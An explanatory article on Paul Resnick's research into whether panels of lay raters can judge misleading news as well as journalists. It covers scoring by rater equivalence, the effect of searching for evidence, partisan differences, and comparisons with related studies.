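# Paul Resnick's research on crowd judgments of misinformation

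## Asking ordinary people to judge misinformation, and how to score them

Paul Resnick is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studies how online systems can pool the judgments of many people. He and his collaborators have tested whether groups of ordinary people can recognize misleading news articles, and how closely their ratings match those of journalists. He came to that subject from recommender systems. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) presented software for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and servers used the scores of people who had previously agreed with a reader to predict how much that reader would like an unread article. By his own account, Resnick next worked on reputation systems, such as the feedback scores that help strangers trade on eBay. From 2018 to 2025 he ran the Iffy Quotient,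 a measure of how much attention unreliable news sites received on Facebook and Twitter.

GroupLens predicted how much each reader would like an article, so two readers could get different predictions for the same article and both could be right. But a platform that wants to label an article as misleading, or show it to fewer people, needs one verdict for everybody. Some raters may also have political reasons to judge the article inaccurately.

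### Why platforms looked to crowds

Professional fact-checkers cover very little of what people post. According to Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program*, Facebook's partners in the United States completed 302 fact-checks of Facebook content in January 2020. The platform's 200 million American users were posting millions of items a day. The checks were also slow. PolitiFact, one of the partners, finished only nine of its 54 within a day of the original post. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) argue that when so few stories are checked, readers who see warnings on some may assume that a story without one has passed a check. They also cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, thought fact-checkers were biased, an accusation that is harder to make against a group with members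 from both parties.

In *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, Silverman (2019) announced a Facebook pilot in which paid community reviewers would look for evidence and pass their findings to the fact-checkers. Several platforms have since gone further, and *Trust the crowd* (2026) lists X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok among those that have launched or piloted fact-checks written by users.

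More fact-checkers would not close the whole gap, because fact-checkers examine claims and an article can mislead without making a false one. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez et al., 2021) gives the example of an article that only asks a question, but in a way that invites the wrong answer. A true story can also mislead by leaving something out. One of the most popular stories on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots.

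That example comes from Jennifer Allen, who with Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much such content matters. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) describes their study of some 13,000 Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged were more persuasive to the people who saw them, but few people did. Unflagged stories that encouraged doubt about vaccines reached so many more users that the researchers estimated their total effect at 46 times that of the flagged posts. The estimate relies on survey responses and a model, and it counts every story that discouraged vaccination, whether or not it was misleading. Even if the true ratio is much smaller, a search for false claims would miss a lot of influential material.

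### Gut reactions, inexperience and partisanship

Resnick and colleagues describe three worries about lay raters, people who rate content but aren't journalists or fact-checkers.

One concern is that ordinary people will judge by gut reaction. Misinformation spreads because users share and upvote it, often without thinking about it or even reading it, and these same users would be the judges. But sharing and rating are different tasks. In earlier work by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, prompting people to think about accuracy brought their sharing intentions closer to the articles' actual accuracy. Presumably some of them could already tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones but had not been trying to.

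Inexperience is harder to fix with a prompt. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew found that journalists assessing an unfamiliar article tend to leave it to look up the author and publisher and to check whether other outlets report the same thing. This is called lateral reading. College students, and even history professors, stayed on the page and judged it by its own features. They judged worse because a dishonest publisher can make a site look professional or give itself an official-sounding name, but has much less control over what everyone else writes. Lateral reading is fairly easy to teach. After two 75-minute sessions, students searched and reasoned better.

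Partisanship is another concern, since Americans have disagreed along party lines even about checkable facts such as the size of the crowd at Trump's inauguration. Before Resnick's experiment, research had found that Democratic and Republican crowd workers largely agreed on which websites were mainstream and which were hyperpartisan or fake, but other studies had found that political affiliation influenced judgments of sources and individual articles.

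### What averaging can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to use more of them. A panel, in this sense, is a group of people who judge the same item independently and whose ratings the researchers then average. To show what this achieves, Resnick and colleagues treat each rating as a sum:

rating = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the article's correct rating, which nobody can observe directly. The group offset is the gap between the truth and the average rating that the whole pool of similar raters would give. Noise is how far one person's rating is from that average because of fatigue, distraction or personal quirks.

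Averaging over *n* independent raters reduces the variance of the noise to 1/*n* of what it was for one rater, but leaves the offset unchanged. Suppose an article deserves a 6 on a seven-point scale of misleadingness, but the pool of raters would on average give it a 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A single rater might easily say 3 or 7. The mean of sixteen raters has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so it will nearly always land between 4 and 6. Adding a thousand more raters would bring the mean very close to 5, which is one point too low.

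The offset can come from limited expertise or from ideology. Putting liberals and conservatives on the same panel reduces the ideological offset to the extent that the two sides err in opposite directions and by similar amounts. It doesn't correct mistakes that both sides make. The ratings also need to be independent, because a mixed panel doesn't correct mistakes that raters pick up from one another or from a source they have all read.

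### Scoring a panel without an answer key

If nobody can observe the truth, nobody can measure a panel's distance from it. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, measure something else: how well a panel predicts what one more person would say. The paper, which first appeared under the title *Survey Equivalence*, deals mainly with classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but the procedure works just as well for comparing groups of people. Applied to news articles, it goes like this:

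1. Hold out one rater. In Resnick's misinformation experiment this is a held-out journalist, whose ratings stay out of every panel and serve only to score them.
2. For each article, pick one lay rating at random. Then pick two and average them, then three, and so on up to the number available.
3. For each panel size, compute the correlation across all the articles between the panel's averages and the held-out journalist's ratings. Repeat this with many random picks, and with each journalist held out in turn, and average the results.
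4. Plot the score against the size of the panel. This graph is the power curve. It normally climbs quickly and then flattens, because each additional rater removes less noise than the one before.

The power curve can be used to express any other score as a number of people. When a classifier or a single journalist is scored against the same held-out journalists, its rater equivalence is the panel size at which the power curve first reaches that score. For example, if three lay raters score 0.64 and four score 0.66, a classifier that scores 0.65 is halfway between them, so its rater equivalence is 3.5. This corresponds to using four raters on half of the articles and three on the rest. If even the largest panel scores lower than the classifier, the rater equivalence can only be reported as greater than that panel's size.

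Rater equivalence expresses performance as a number of people, which is often easier to interpret than a raw performance figure. Resnick and colleagues reanalyzed a program that used linguistic cues to predict whether people would rate a news event as "certainly accurate". Its developers had reported precision and recall of 50 to 75%, but its rater equivalence was 0.48, so asking one person to rate about half of the events would have worked as well. Reddit's votes did only somewhat better. Although most of the images in that analysis had hundreds or thousands of votes, the vote totals were worse than a poll of three people at predicting which of two images people would prefer.

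The measure has weaknesses. Where the power curve is nearly flat, a small change in score can move the equivalence by several raters. Combining the panel's ratings poorly makes the panel look weaker and whatever it is compared with look stronger; with a cruder formula, the equivalence of Reddit's votes rose from 2.39 to 11.41. Correlation also ignores constant errors. A panel that rated every article one point too harshly would get the same score, even though a platform that acted on every rating above 5 would act on too many articles.

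### Why both sides need the same target

Comparisons between panels can easily mislead if the panels are scored against different targets. The average of three experts' judgments is less noisy than one expert's judgment, so any panel's judgments correlate better with the average.

In Resnick's experiment, one journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65. Suppose a lay panel's ratings correlate with a single journalist's at 0.60, so the panel predicts a journalist's ratings less well than another journalist does. If the panel is instead scored against the average of three journalists, and the journalists' noise is independent and equally large, its correlation rises to about 0.69. The panel now appears better than the journalists, with their 0.65, even though all the ratings are the same.

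Resnick and colleagues cite the study by Allen and her co-authors as an example of this. Its main chart compares how well lay panels correlated with the average of three fact-checkers to how well the individual fact-checkers correlated with each other. A supplementary chart has the like-for-like comparison. Scoring everyone against a single held-out journalist avoids the problem. It also requires fewer journalists, who are scarce in these studies. With four of them, holding out one leaves three to form a panel for comparison.

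### When one person is a good enough standard

Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a program against each rater separately and then averaging the scores, because scoring it against the raters' majority vote hides disagreement. Suppose 60% of people would call each comment in a set abusive, and a program calls all of them abusive. The program agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, but it agrees with the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, and with that of a huge panel almost 100% of the time. If the 40% who disagree have a legitimate view, the program's score should be 60%.

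Whether the advice applies depends on two properties of the task, objectivity and equanimity. Objectivity means that each item has a correct answer, so disagreement among raters is error. Whether a patient has a tumor is objective in this sense, but people can disagree about whether a joke is funny without anyone being mistaken. Equanimity means that all errors are equally bad, however obvious the right answer was. A missed tumor does the patient the same harm whether it was easy or hard to see, but missing one that 90% of radiologists would have caught may be a much bigger legal problem for the hospital.

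| Is there an objective truth? | Are all errors equally bad? | What to score against |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either way | One rater at a time, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | One rater at a time, then average the scores |
| Yes | Yes, and true labels exist | The true labels |
| Yes | Yes, but no true labels exist | No method has a theoretical justification |

When a true answer exists but obvious errors are worse than others, the paper's advice is pragmatic. Other formulas could also penalize obvious errors more heavily, but the recommended one needs only the individual ratings. When true labels exist, even late or expensive ones such as biopsy results, the paper recommends getting them for at least a sample of items.

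The authors are frank about the problem in the bottom row, where a true answer exists but nobody can ever observe it. They simulated a program that was right 99% of the time and scored it against raters who were right on 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. The program agreed with a single rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time, and an analyst could not infer its real accuracy from either figure. Larger panels do not guarantee the right ranking either. In one constructed case, the better of two programs scored higher against a single rater but lower against the majority of three. The authors concede that the margins were tiny, but someone without true labels cannot know whether their own case is similar. They expect the situation to be uncommon, because a truth that nobody can ever observe usually turns out to be a matter of judgment.

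Misinformation falls in more than one row. Whether a celebrity has died is a matter of fact, and the truth normally comes out, so a platform could later check a sample of such verdicts. Whether an article is misleading as a whole depends on emphasis, omission and what readers take away from it, and informed people will disagree. Even someone who believes in a single right answer will probably mind more about missing an article that nine in ten journalists would call false than one that splits them evenly. Scoring against one journalist at a time is reasonable for someone who accepts that informed people disagree, or who weighs mistakes by how many journalists would call the article false. It is much harder to defend for someone who thinks that every article either is or isn't misleading and that all mistakes matter equally.

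The score also depends on whose ratings are held out. Resnick and colleagues call journalists' ratings an "alloyed gold standard", the best available indicator though not a pure one. They favor journalists because they follow the news closely and have a professional ethos of keeping their opinions out of their assessments. But journalists, like any pool of raters, can have a group offset, and a lay panel that shares it may outscore a panel that is closer to the truth. The score therefore measures how well a panel can stand in for journalists, and people who distrust journalists have less reason to be impressed by it.

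## The experiment: judging articles with and without looking for evidence

In March 2020 Resnick and three University of Michigan colleagues, Aljohara Alfayez, Jane Im and Eric Gilbert, paid about 1,300 Americans to rate news articles. They published the results in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2023. They wanted to know whether lay raters judge better when the task makes them look at outside evidence, as journalists do by habit. The raters received no training in lateral reading, but the instructions required some of them to search for evidence.

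Resnick and colleagues report that another team chose more than half of the articles from a pool Facebook had supplied. Facebook was already trying out paid community reviewers, so it had an interest in whether they could do the job.

### Three versions of one task

The researchers started with 374 English-language articles from two other teams' studies. Six links had died by the time the journalists rated the articles, which left 368 for the analysis. The lay raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each was randomly assigned to one condition and stayed in it:

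- **No research:** open the article, then rate it.
- **Individual research:** search for evidence that supports or challenges the article, paste in the search terms and a link to the best evidence, then rate the article.
- **Collective research:** open links that people in the individual-research condition had found, choose the one with the best evidence, then rate the article.

Everyone rated how misleading the article was, from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading"). In pilot tests, asking how misleading an article was, rather than how truthful, had helped people think about the article as a whole. Raters also answered a separate question about how harmful it would be if people were misinformed about the topic. Without that question, some raters might have rated a false story as less misleading because it was trivial, while others judged only its accuracy.

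The researchers chose the links for the collective-research condition after all the individual-research ratings for an article were in. They took the link submitted most often by liberals, by moderates, by conservatives and by all raters combined. These were often the same link, so many articles had fewer than four. The researchers wanted to show people evidence that raters with other politics had found.

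Raters answered two standard survey questions, one on party and one on ideology. Those who leaned both liberal and Democratic counted as liberals, those who leaned both conservative and Republican counted as conservatives, and everyone else counted as moderates. In each condition, 18 people from each group rated every article, for 54 ratings per article per condition and about 60,000 in all. The raters were younger and better educated than Americans in general, and they had passed quizzes on the instructions and on politics. The typical rater judged 14 articles, but at least one person in each condition judged more than 350.

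The lay panels were judged against four journalists who had just finished a selective mid-career fellowship. Three worked in the United States, and the fourth had covered American politics for years. The journalists used the individual-research version of the task, so the lay panels had to predict what a journalist would conclude after a search. One journalist felt unable to judge 54 of the articles. On average, one journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65. The mean of two journalists' ratings correlated with a third's at 0.70, and the mean of three correlated with the fourth's at 0.73.

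### What the evidence changed

Raters who had looked at evidence agreed more with one another, divided less by party and came closer to the journalists.

| | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-conservative correlation | 0.819 | 0.876 | 0.904 |
| Agreement among raters | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.510 |
| One lay rater's correlation with one journalist | 0.463 | 0.521 | 0.524 |
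| Lay raters equal to one journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
| Lay raters equal to two journalists | more than 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Lay raters equal to three journalists | more than 54 | 15.22 | more than 54 |

Agreement among raters is an intraclass correlation, which is roughly how well one randomly chosen rater's scores predict another's. The liberal-conservative correlation compares the 18 liberals' average rating of each article with the 18 conservatives' average. The last three rows are rater equivalences, read off the power curves.

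A single lay rater who had searched still predicted a journalist's opinion much less well than another journalist did. But four such raters together did about as well as one journalist, while it took eight raters who hadn't searched to do the same. Even 54 people who hadn't searched couldn't match two journalists, while 16 who had each searched could match three.

That last result is less secure than the others. To see how much the findings depended on the particular articles, Resnick and colleagues drew 500 random samples from the set, with replacement, and recalculated everything for each. Individual research beat no research in all 500 samples, whatever the panel size. Eighteen raters who had searched beat two journalists every time, but they beat three journalists in only 65.7% of the samples. Fifty-four raters beat three journalists in 97.4%. The resampling varied only the articles,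 not the four journalists on whom all the benchmarks rest. As a check, the team scored the panels on the first collection of articles against three professional fact-checkers from the study by Allen and her co-authors, and found similar results.

The large panel of raters was better than a small panel of journalists at predicting what one more journalist would say. The University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023) overstates this result when it says the research indicates that a large panel "would make better judgments than a small panel of journalists". In the same article, Resnick says more carefully that crowd judgments may be a reasonable proxy for the truth where a panel of journalists is too expensive or impossible to assemble, but only if the raters search for evidence first.

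### Why more agreement didn't make better panels

Raters who used collective research agreed with each other most and were least divided along partisan lines, and individually they did as well as raters who had searched for themselves. But large panels did better with individual research, because of what happens when ratings are averaged.

Let *r* be the correlation between one lay rater and one journalist, *p* the correlation between two lay raters, and *k* the size of the panel. If every rater's scores have a variance of 1, the sum of *k* ratings has a covariance with the journalist's ratings in proportion to *kr*. Its own variance is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*p*, because each rater contributes some variance and each pair of raters contributes some more by agreeing. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

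panel's correlation with a journalist = *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*))

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit this formula to a 1978 paper by Robin Hogarth. Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger (1990), in *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity*, found that a simple equation of this kind predicted extremely accurately how well real judges performed when averaged.

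A higher *r* raises the panel's correlation with a journalist, but a higher *p* lowers it, because a new member who agrees with the existing members adds little information. As the panel grows, this correlation approaches a ceiling of *r*/√*p*. The table below applies the formula to the experiment's averages, using the agreement figure as a stand-in for *p*. The results are approximate and do not come from the published paper.

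| Panel size | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 54 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ceiling | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The approximation is slightly high, since the published figure for 18 raters who had searched is 0.74. The curves are so flat that even this small error changes the number of raters needed. By the formula, 11 raters who had searched should equal three journalists, but the published power curve gives 15.22. Much of that gap comes from the exact value of *p*. The paper also gives the average correlation between pairs of these raters as 0.47, and using that instead of 0.458 raises the estimate from 11 to 13. But the formula reproduces the order of the conditions. It also explains why 54 collective-research raters weren't enough to equal three journalists, since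 their ceiling is almost exactly the journalists' 0.73.

Raters agreed with each other more after collective research than after individual research (0.510 versus 0.458), but a rater's correlation with a journalist was nearly the same (0.524 versus 0.521). Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led people into the same mistakes. When people search separately, some will find a poor source and others a better one, so their errors will partly cancel.

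That explanation fits what is known about crowds, though the experiment didn't test it directly. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) show mathematically that the best person to add to a crowd is one whose judgments differ as much as possible from everyone else's, and that this person can be a better choice than someone more skilled. They also cite an experiment in which people who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers, which can make the crowd less accurate. The raters in Resnick's experiment shared only links, which is a weaker kind of influence.

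The advantage of individual research appears with only a few raters. With a single rater, collective research came out ahead in 71.5% of the resampled article sets, but with five raters, individual research was ahead in 98.4%. Resnick and his co-authors think a hybrid, which they didn't test in this experiment, would probably work best. People would search for themselves and also look at links found by others, especially others with different politics.

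Journalists correlate with each other at 0.65, so by the same formula a very large panel of them would approach a correlation of √0.65, or about 0.81. Even an unlimited crowd of lay raters who had searched for evidence would level off at about 0.77. The lay panel can beat three journalists because three people are too few to average out their individual quirks, but it wouldn't beat thirty.

### Whose bias?

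In the model of truth, group offset and noise, averaging the ratings of 18 people removes nearly all the noise. The ratings of two random raters who had searched for evidence correlated at 0.47, while the averages of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. The Spearman-Brown formula, which *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) describes as a way to estimate the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from the reliability of one, also predicts 0.94.

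But when one group of 18 was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was only 0.88, so the two sides must have had different offsets. Evidence brought them closer together, and less noise alone can't explain the change. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of an 18-person average would have risen only from 0.93 without research to 0.95 with collective research, while the liberal-conservative correlation rose from 0.82 to 0.90.

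The liberals were also much closer to the journalists, as the rater equivalences for one-sided panels show:

| Panel | Journalists to match | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals only | One | 3.54 | 2.13 | 2.20 |
| Liberals only | Two | 10.42 | 3.91 | 5.11 |
| Liberals only | Three | more than 18 | 6.82 | 13.81 |
| Conservatives only | One | more than 18 | 5.48 | 9.68 |
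| Conservatives only | Two or three | more than 18 | more than 18 | more than 18 |

Searching for evidence helped both liberals and conservatives. Six conservatives who had searched could match one journalist, while 18 who hadn't searched could not. Among people who had searched, liberals still did better than conservatives. Seven liberals did as well as three journalists, but 18 conservatives couldn't match two. By this measure, a liberal panel is also better than a balanced one of the same size.

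One explanation is that the liberal raters were better informed, or better at judging news, and so came closer to the truth, as the journalists did. Another is that the journalists and the liberals shared a political bias. Suppose that both groups rate an article attacking a Republican senator 2 on average, while conservatives rate it 4. If the correct rating is 2, the conservatives are too harsh. If it is 3, the journalists and liberals are too lenient, and a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives would be right. But over many such articles, the liberal panel would still get the better score because it agrees more with the journalists.

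Resnick and colleagues say they cannot tell these explanations apart. To the extent that ideology pulled the liberals away from the truth, it must have pulled the journalists in a similar direction. But if the liberals' errors came only from limited expertise, their closeness to the journalists is not evidence that the journalists were biased. The effect of searching is uncertain too. The researchers think it plausible that evidence moved both sides toward the truth, but they could observe only that it moved them toward each other and toward the journalists. The journalists had also searched, so some of the closer agreement may come from people reading the same coverage.

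Even without a partisan dispute, how well a crowd appears to judge articles can depend on which profession's experts it is compared with. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), students and freelance workers rated the credibility of news articles. The ratings from panels of about 15 correlated at 0.87 with journalists' ratings but only 0.72 with scientists', and increasing the panels to 25 didn't improve the correlation with scientists. These correlations are with the combined ratings of three experts, so they aren't comparable with the 0.74 in Resnick's experiment.

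### The results on political articles

Partisan disagreement fell overall, but the change varied widely between kinds of article. Facebook had classified 109 of the 207 articles in the first collection as political.

| Liberal-conservative correlation | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
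| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Research helped on the political articles, where there was most room for improvement. But liberals and conservatives who had searched still agreed less about political articles than those who did no research agreed about the other articles. Collective research, which showed people links from the other side, reduced partisan disagreement most overall, but it did slightly worse than individual research on political articles.

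In the second collection, searching for evidence barely changed partisan disagreement, so nearly all of the overall effect comes from the first. One possible reason is how the other teams chose the articles. Those in the first collection all had a factual claim in the headline or opening, which gives a searcher something definite to check. The second collection consisted of popular articles from several types of news site, whether or not they made such a claim. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, searching will reduce partisan disagreement less when an article misleads by emphasis or omission.

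### Were the searchers simply better raters?

The researchers assigned people to conditions before the qualification test, which used each person's assigned version of the task. In the individual-research condition the task was longer and the instructions were harder, so more people gave up or failed the quiz. Only 28% of recruits qualified (622 of 2,185), compared with 41% in the no-research condition (623 of 1,530). In the first version of the paper, *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that the people who were left may have been more diligent or skilled, which could account for part of the improvement.

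Rough arithmetic suggests that the problem is serious. Suppose that searching had no effect, and that the harder test removed the weakest 30% of the people who would have passed the easier one. Removing them would explain the whole rise in a single rater's correlation with a journalist, from 0.46 to 0.52, if their average correlation was about 0.33. That is low, but quite possible for people who were barely paying attention.

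One reason to doubt that selection explains everything is the collective-research condition. In that condition, 39% of recruits qualified, almost as many as in the no-research condition, yet the raters also reached 0.52. Looking at evidence therefore seems to help even without a stricter test.

Careless raters add noise, which lowers *r* and √*p* in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect *r*/√*p*, the ceiling for large panels. Removing careless people would let a panel reach its ceiling with fewer members, but wouldn't raise the ceiling from 0.71 to 0.77. To raise it, the test would have to select people whose considered opinions were already closer to the journalists'. This is possible, since a test that involves searching may well favor people who are good at searching.

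People also dropped out after the test, this time more often in the no-research condition. About 80% of those who qualified for individual research went on to rate at least one article, compared with 65% in the no-research condition. Overall, 23% of the original recruits became raters in the individual-research condition and 26% in the no-research condition. Although these shares are similar, people left the two conditions for different reasons, and the remaining raters' abilities may still have differed.

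A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same qualification test, including a search, and only then assign the conditions. If the test turned out to cause most of the improvement, a platform could use it once to choose its raters and then let them judge articles without searching each time.

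## Why other studies found weaker crowds, and whether searching can mislead

Resnick's team took its articles from two studies running at about the same time, which reached opposite conclusions about crowds. Facebook funded Resnick's study and sponsored two workshops where the three teams shared designs and early results. Resnick was also a paid consultant to the company until May 2020. A more serious problem emerged in later experiments, where searching online made people more likely to believe false articles.

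### An encouraging study and a discouraging one

Allen and colleagues started with 796 articles from Facebook, whose software had favored widely shared posts, civic and health topics, and content that looked likely to be false. They dropped dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or lede (the opening lines), then drew 207 at random. Each of 1,128 Mechanical Turk workers rated 20 articles. Half saw only the headline and lede, and the other half also saw the publisher's web domain. Three professional fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article. When workers could see the domain, the average of 22 lay ratings correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, compared with a correlation of 0.62 among the fact-checkers' own ratings. A rating took about 36 seconds, so a panel of ten cost roughly 90 cents per article.

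Allen and her co-authors could not audit how Facebook chose the articles, and they concede that the company might have supplied easy ones to make crowdsourcing look good. But crowds did substantially better on headlines that researchers had picked for an earlier study, so Facebook's articles were at least harder than those.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached less encouraging conclusions in *Moderating with the Mob*. Every day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and politically unclear. About 90 Americans and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication, and the fact-checkers' most common answer counted as correct. The team collected 12,883 lay ratings of 135 articles.

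Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two members of the research team, give the main results in a separate article, *A Modest Ox*. When the team combined a crowd's answers by simple rules, such as taking the most common one, the crowd was right less than 63% of the time. Crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the most common answer of the other fact-checkers 72.8% of the time. Machine-learning programs that combined the crowd's answers did better than the simple rules, and the best reached 68%, against 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

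### How much of the disagreement is real?

Some of the difference between the studies comes from the unequal scoring targets in Allen's main chart, which make the lay panels look better. A rough conversion turns the panel's 0.66 into about 0.57 against a single fact-checker, which is below the fact-checkers' own 0.62. The like-for-like data in the appendix show the same pattern. Resnick and colleagues note that even fifty lay raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker.

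The benchmark in the Godel study is also flawed, but it is hard to tell whether it favors the crowds or the fact-checkers. The team scored crowds against the whole panel of fact-checkers, but could only score each fact-checker against the others. A smaller panel gives a noisier verdict, so the benchmark was probably too low and the crowds were further behind than they seemed. But the team also counted a 2–2 tie as "not misinformation", which may have raised the benchmark.

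Chance could also account for much of the gap. In Resnick and colleagues' comparison, a random crowd of 25 was right on 62% of the articles and the single fact-checker on 69%. If both were really right 65% of the time, a sample of 135 articles could easily put either score 8 points too high or too low. The margin for the difference between two independent scores would be about 11 points, which is more than even the gap between 63% and 72.8%. The true margin is probably smaller, because both scores come from the same articles and a hard batch would lower both.

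All three studies also relied on very few experts (three, six and four). One or two eccentric experts could make their group look inconsistent, which would make the crowd look good. This seems unlikely for the Facebook articles, because the two teams tried each other's experts and got similar results. The average ratings of the two expert groups correlated at 0.81. Resnick's team could not run this check on the other collection because it didn't have the ratings from Godel's fact-checkers.

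Sanderson and Tucker's own explanations were the choice of articles, the timing, and how much of each article people saw. They thought the choice of articles alone might explain much of the difference. All of theirs came from low-quality sites, while Facebook's included some from mainstream outlets, and their preliminary research suggested that mainstream articles were easier to judge.

Resnick's team could test this because its collection included 98 of the low-quality articles. Lay raters correlated less well with a journalist on these articles, but so did other journalists, and panels of 19 or more lay raters still beat three journalists. So lay panels can judge such articles, although nobody judges them as dependably as other articles. The panels may have been weaker on the 109 political articles from Facebook, where it took about 15 raters to match two journalists and even 54 could not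 match three. Allen and her co-authors, by contrast, had found that crowds did particularly well on political articles relative to fact-checkers, who disagreed more about them. Resnick and colleagues caution that their political sample is small.

Godel's crowds read more than Allen's, so the amount they read cannot explain why they did worse. They had the full article, which should have helped. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* that people who saw the full text agreed with fact-checkers more often than people who saw only the headline and lede, by 5.9 percentage points when the source was visible and 8.9 when it was hidden.

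Resnick and colleagues argue that better-informed raters account for some of the differences between the studies. That could explain the difference from Allen's crowds, who saw only headlines and ledes. It doesn't explain the difference from Godel's, because people in Resnick's no-research condition also just read the article, and eight of them could do as well as a journalist. Other differences must matter there. For example, Resnick's raters had to pass a quiz, and he averaged their scores on a seven-point scale, which preserves mild suspicions that are lost when only the most common answer counts.

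### The timing problem

The articles used in both studies can't show whether crowds are worse at judging fresh news. Resnick's lay raters judged Godel's articles in March 2020, between three weeks and four months after publication, and the journalists didn't judge them until May and June. By then, other outlets and fact-checkers had had time to respond. In the first 72 hours after publication, a searcher may find little except copies of the original story.

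Godel's fact-checkers had the same thin evidence, so judging early would lower the crowd's relative score only if professionals handle thin evidence better. That is plausible, because they follow the news closely and already know more about who spreads disinformation. Resnick and colleagues accept that searching might be less effective soon after publication. They suggest checking how well the ratings Godel's respondents gave in the first days agree with those that Resnick's raters and journalists gave months later. If crowds turn out to be poor early judges, they would be unsuitable for stopping a story while it spreads, but could still be used to review decisions afterwards.

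### When searching makes false articles more believable

The New York University group that ran the Godel study later tested searching directly. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, reports five experiments. The researchers chose popular articles by the same daily procedure used for Resnick's second collection, and again took the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct. The first and fifth experiments compared people who searched, or were encouraged to, with a separate group who got no such prompt. In the other three, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again.

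The figures below are changes in the percentage of ratings that called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3. Same articles three to six months later, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New COVID-19 articles, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
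| 5. New articles, separate groups, search required | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 19% more likely to call a false article true. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. The three before-and-after experiments had no group that judged twice without searching, so second thoughts may explain part of the change, a weakness the first and fifth experiments don't share.

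The results also depend on the fact-checkers, who often disagreed. The researchers rechecked four studies using only the false articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their rating. The effect was in the same direction, but in two of the four studies it was no longer statistically significant.

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Of those who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one site rated unreliable by NewsGuard, a service that scores news sites, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true article. Searchers who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched, but searchers who saw only very reliable sites were not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers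 didn't assign the results at random, and people already inclined to believe the story may have typed different searches.

The search results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these queries brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Even after the researchers excluded the original article from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. One false story claimed that COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of those for "engineered famine" did. Reputable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so searching for it led people back to sites that did. Researchers call this kind of gap in reliable coverage a data void.

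The paper that compared full articles with headlines also included a search experiment on new articles. Encouraging people to search raised the share who called true articles true by 7.1 points, and the share who called false ones true by 5.9. The share who called false articles false did not change, so the net movement on false articles was from "could not determine" to "true". Partisanship does not seem to be the cause, since Aslett and colleagues found an effect at least as large among people whose politics clashed with the article. The method and figures are so close to those of the first *Nature* experiment that the two papers may report the same data, so counting them as separate confirmations would be unwise.

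### Can both findings be right?

Aslett's team counted how many individuals believed a false article, while Resnick's measured how closely a panel's average rating followed a journalist's ratings across a set of articles. A panel can improve on Resnick's measure even as its members become more trusting. For example, people who haven't searched might rate accurate articles 3 on average for misleadingness and false ones 5, while people who have searched rate them 2 and 4.5. The searchers believe false articles more, but the gap between accurate and false articles is wider, at 2.5 points instead of 2, which makes them easier to tell apart.

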